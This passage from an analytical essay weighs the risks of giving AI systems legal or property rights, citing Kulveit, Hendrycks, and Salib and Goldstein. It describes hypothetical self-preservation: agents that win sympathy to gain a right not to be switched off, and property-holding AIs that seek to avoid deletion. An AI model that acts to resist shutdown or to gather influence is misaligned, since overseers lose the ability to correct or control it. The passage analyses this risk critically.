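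Rights could also speed up the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because AIs that kept their earnings would control a growing share of the economy. In Hendrycks's less optimistic story, agents that appeal to human compassion win a right not to be switched off, which makes it harder for people to regain control. Salib and Goldstein's economic rights differ from a right to keep running, but an AI with property would soon seek both, because it could lose that property by being deleted.

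A law would also have to decide which AI held the rights. If they belonged to a session that ended after an hour, it would have little use for a bank account. If they belonged to the model, its developer could still control how it spent its money by changing its goals. Today's agents may not have lasting goals that property would serve, and if they don't, paying them wages would do little to prevent conflict.
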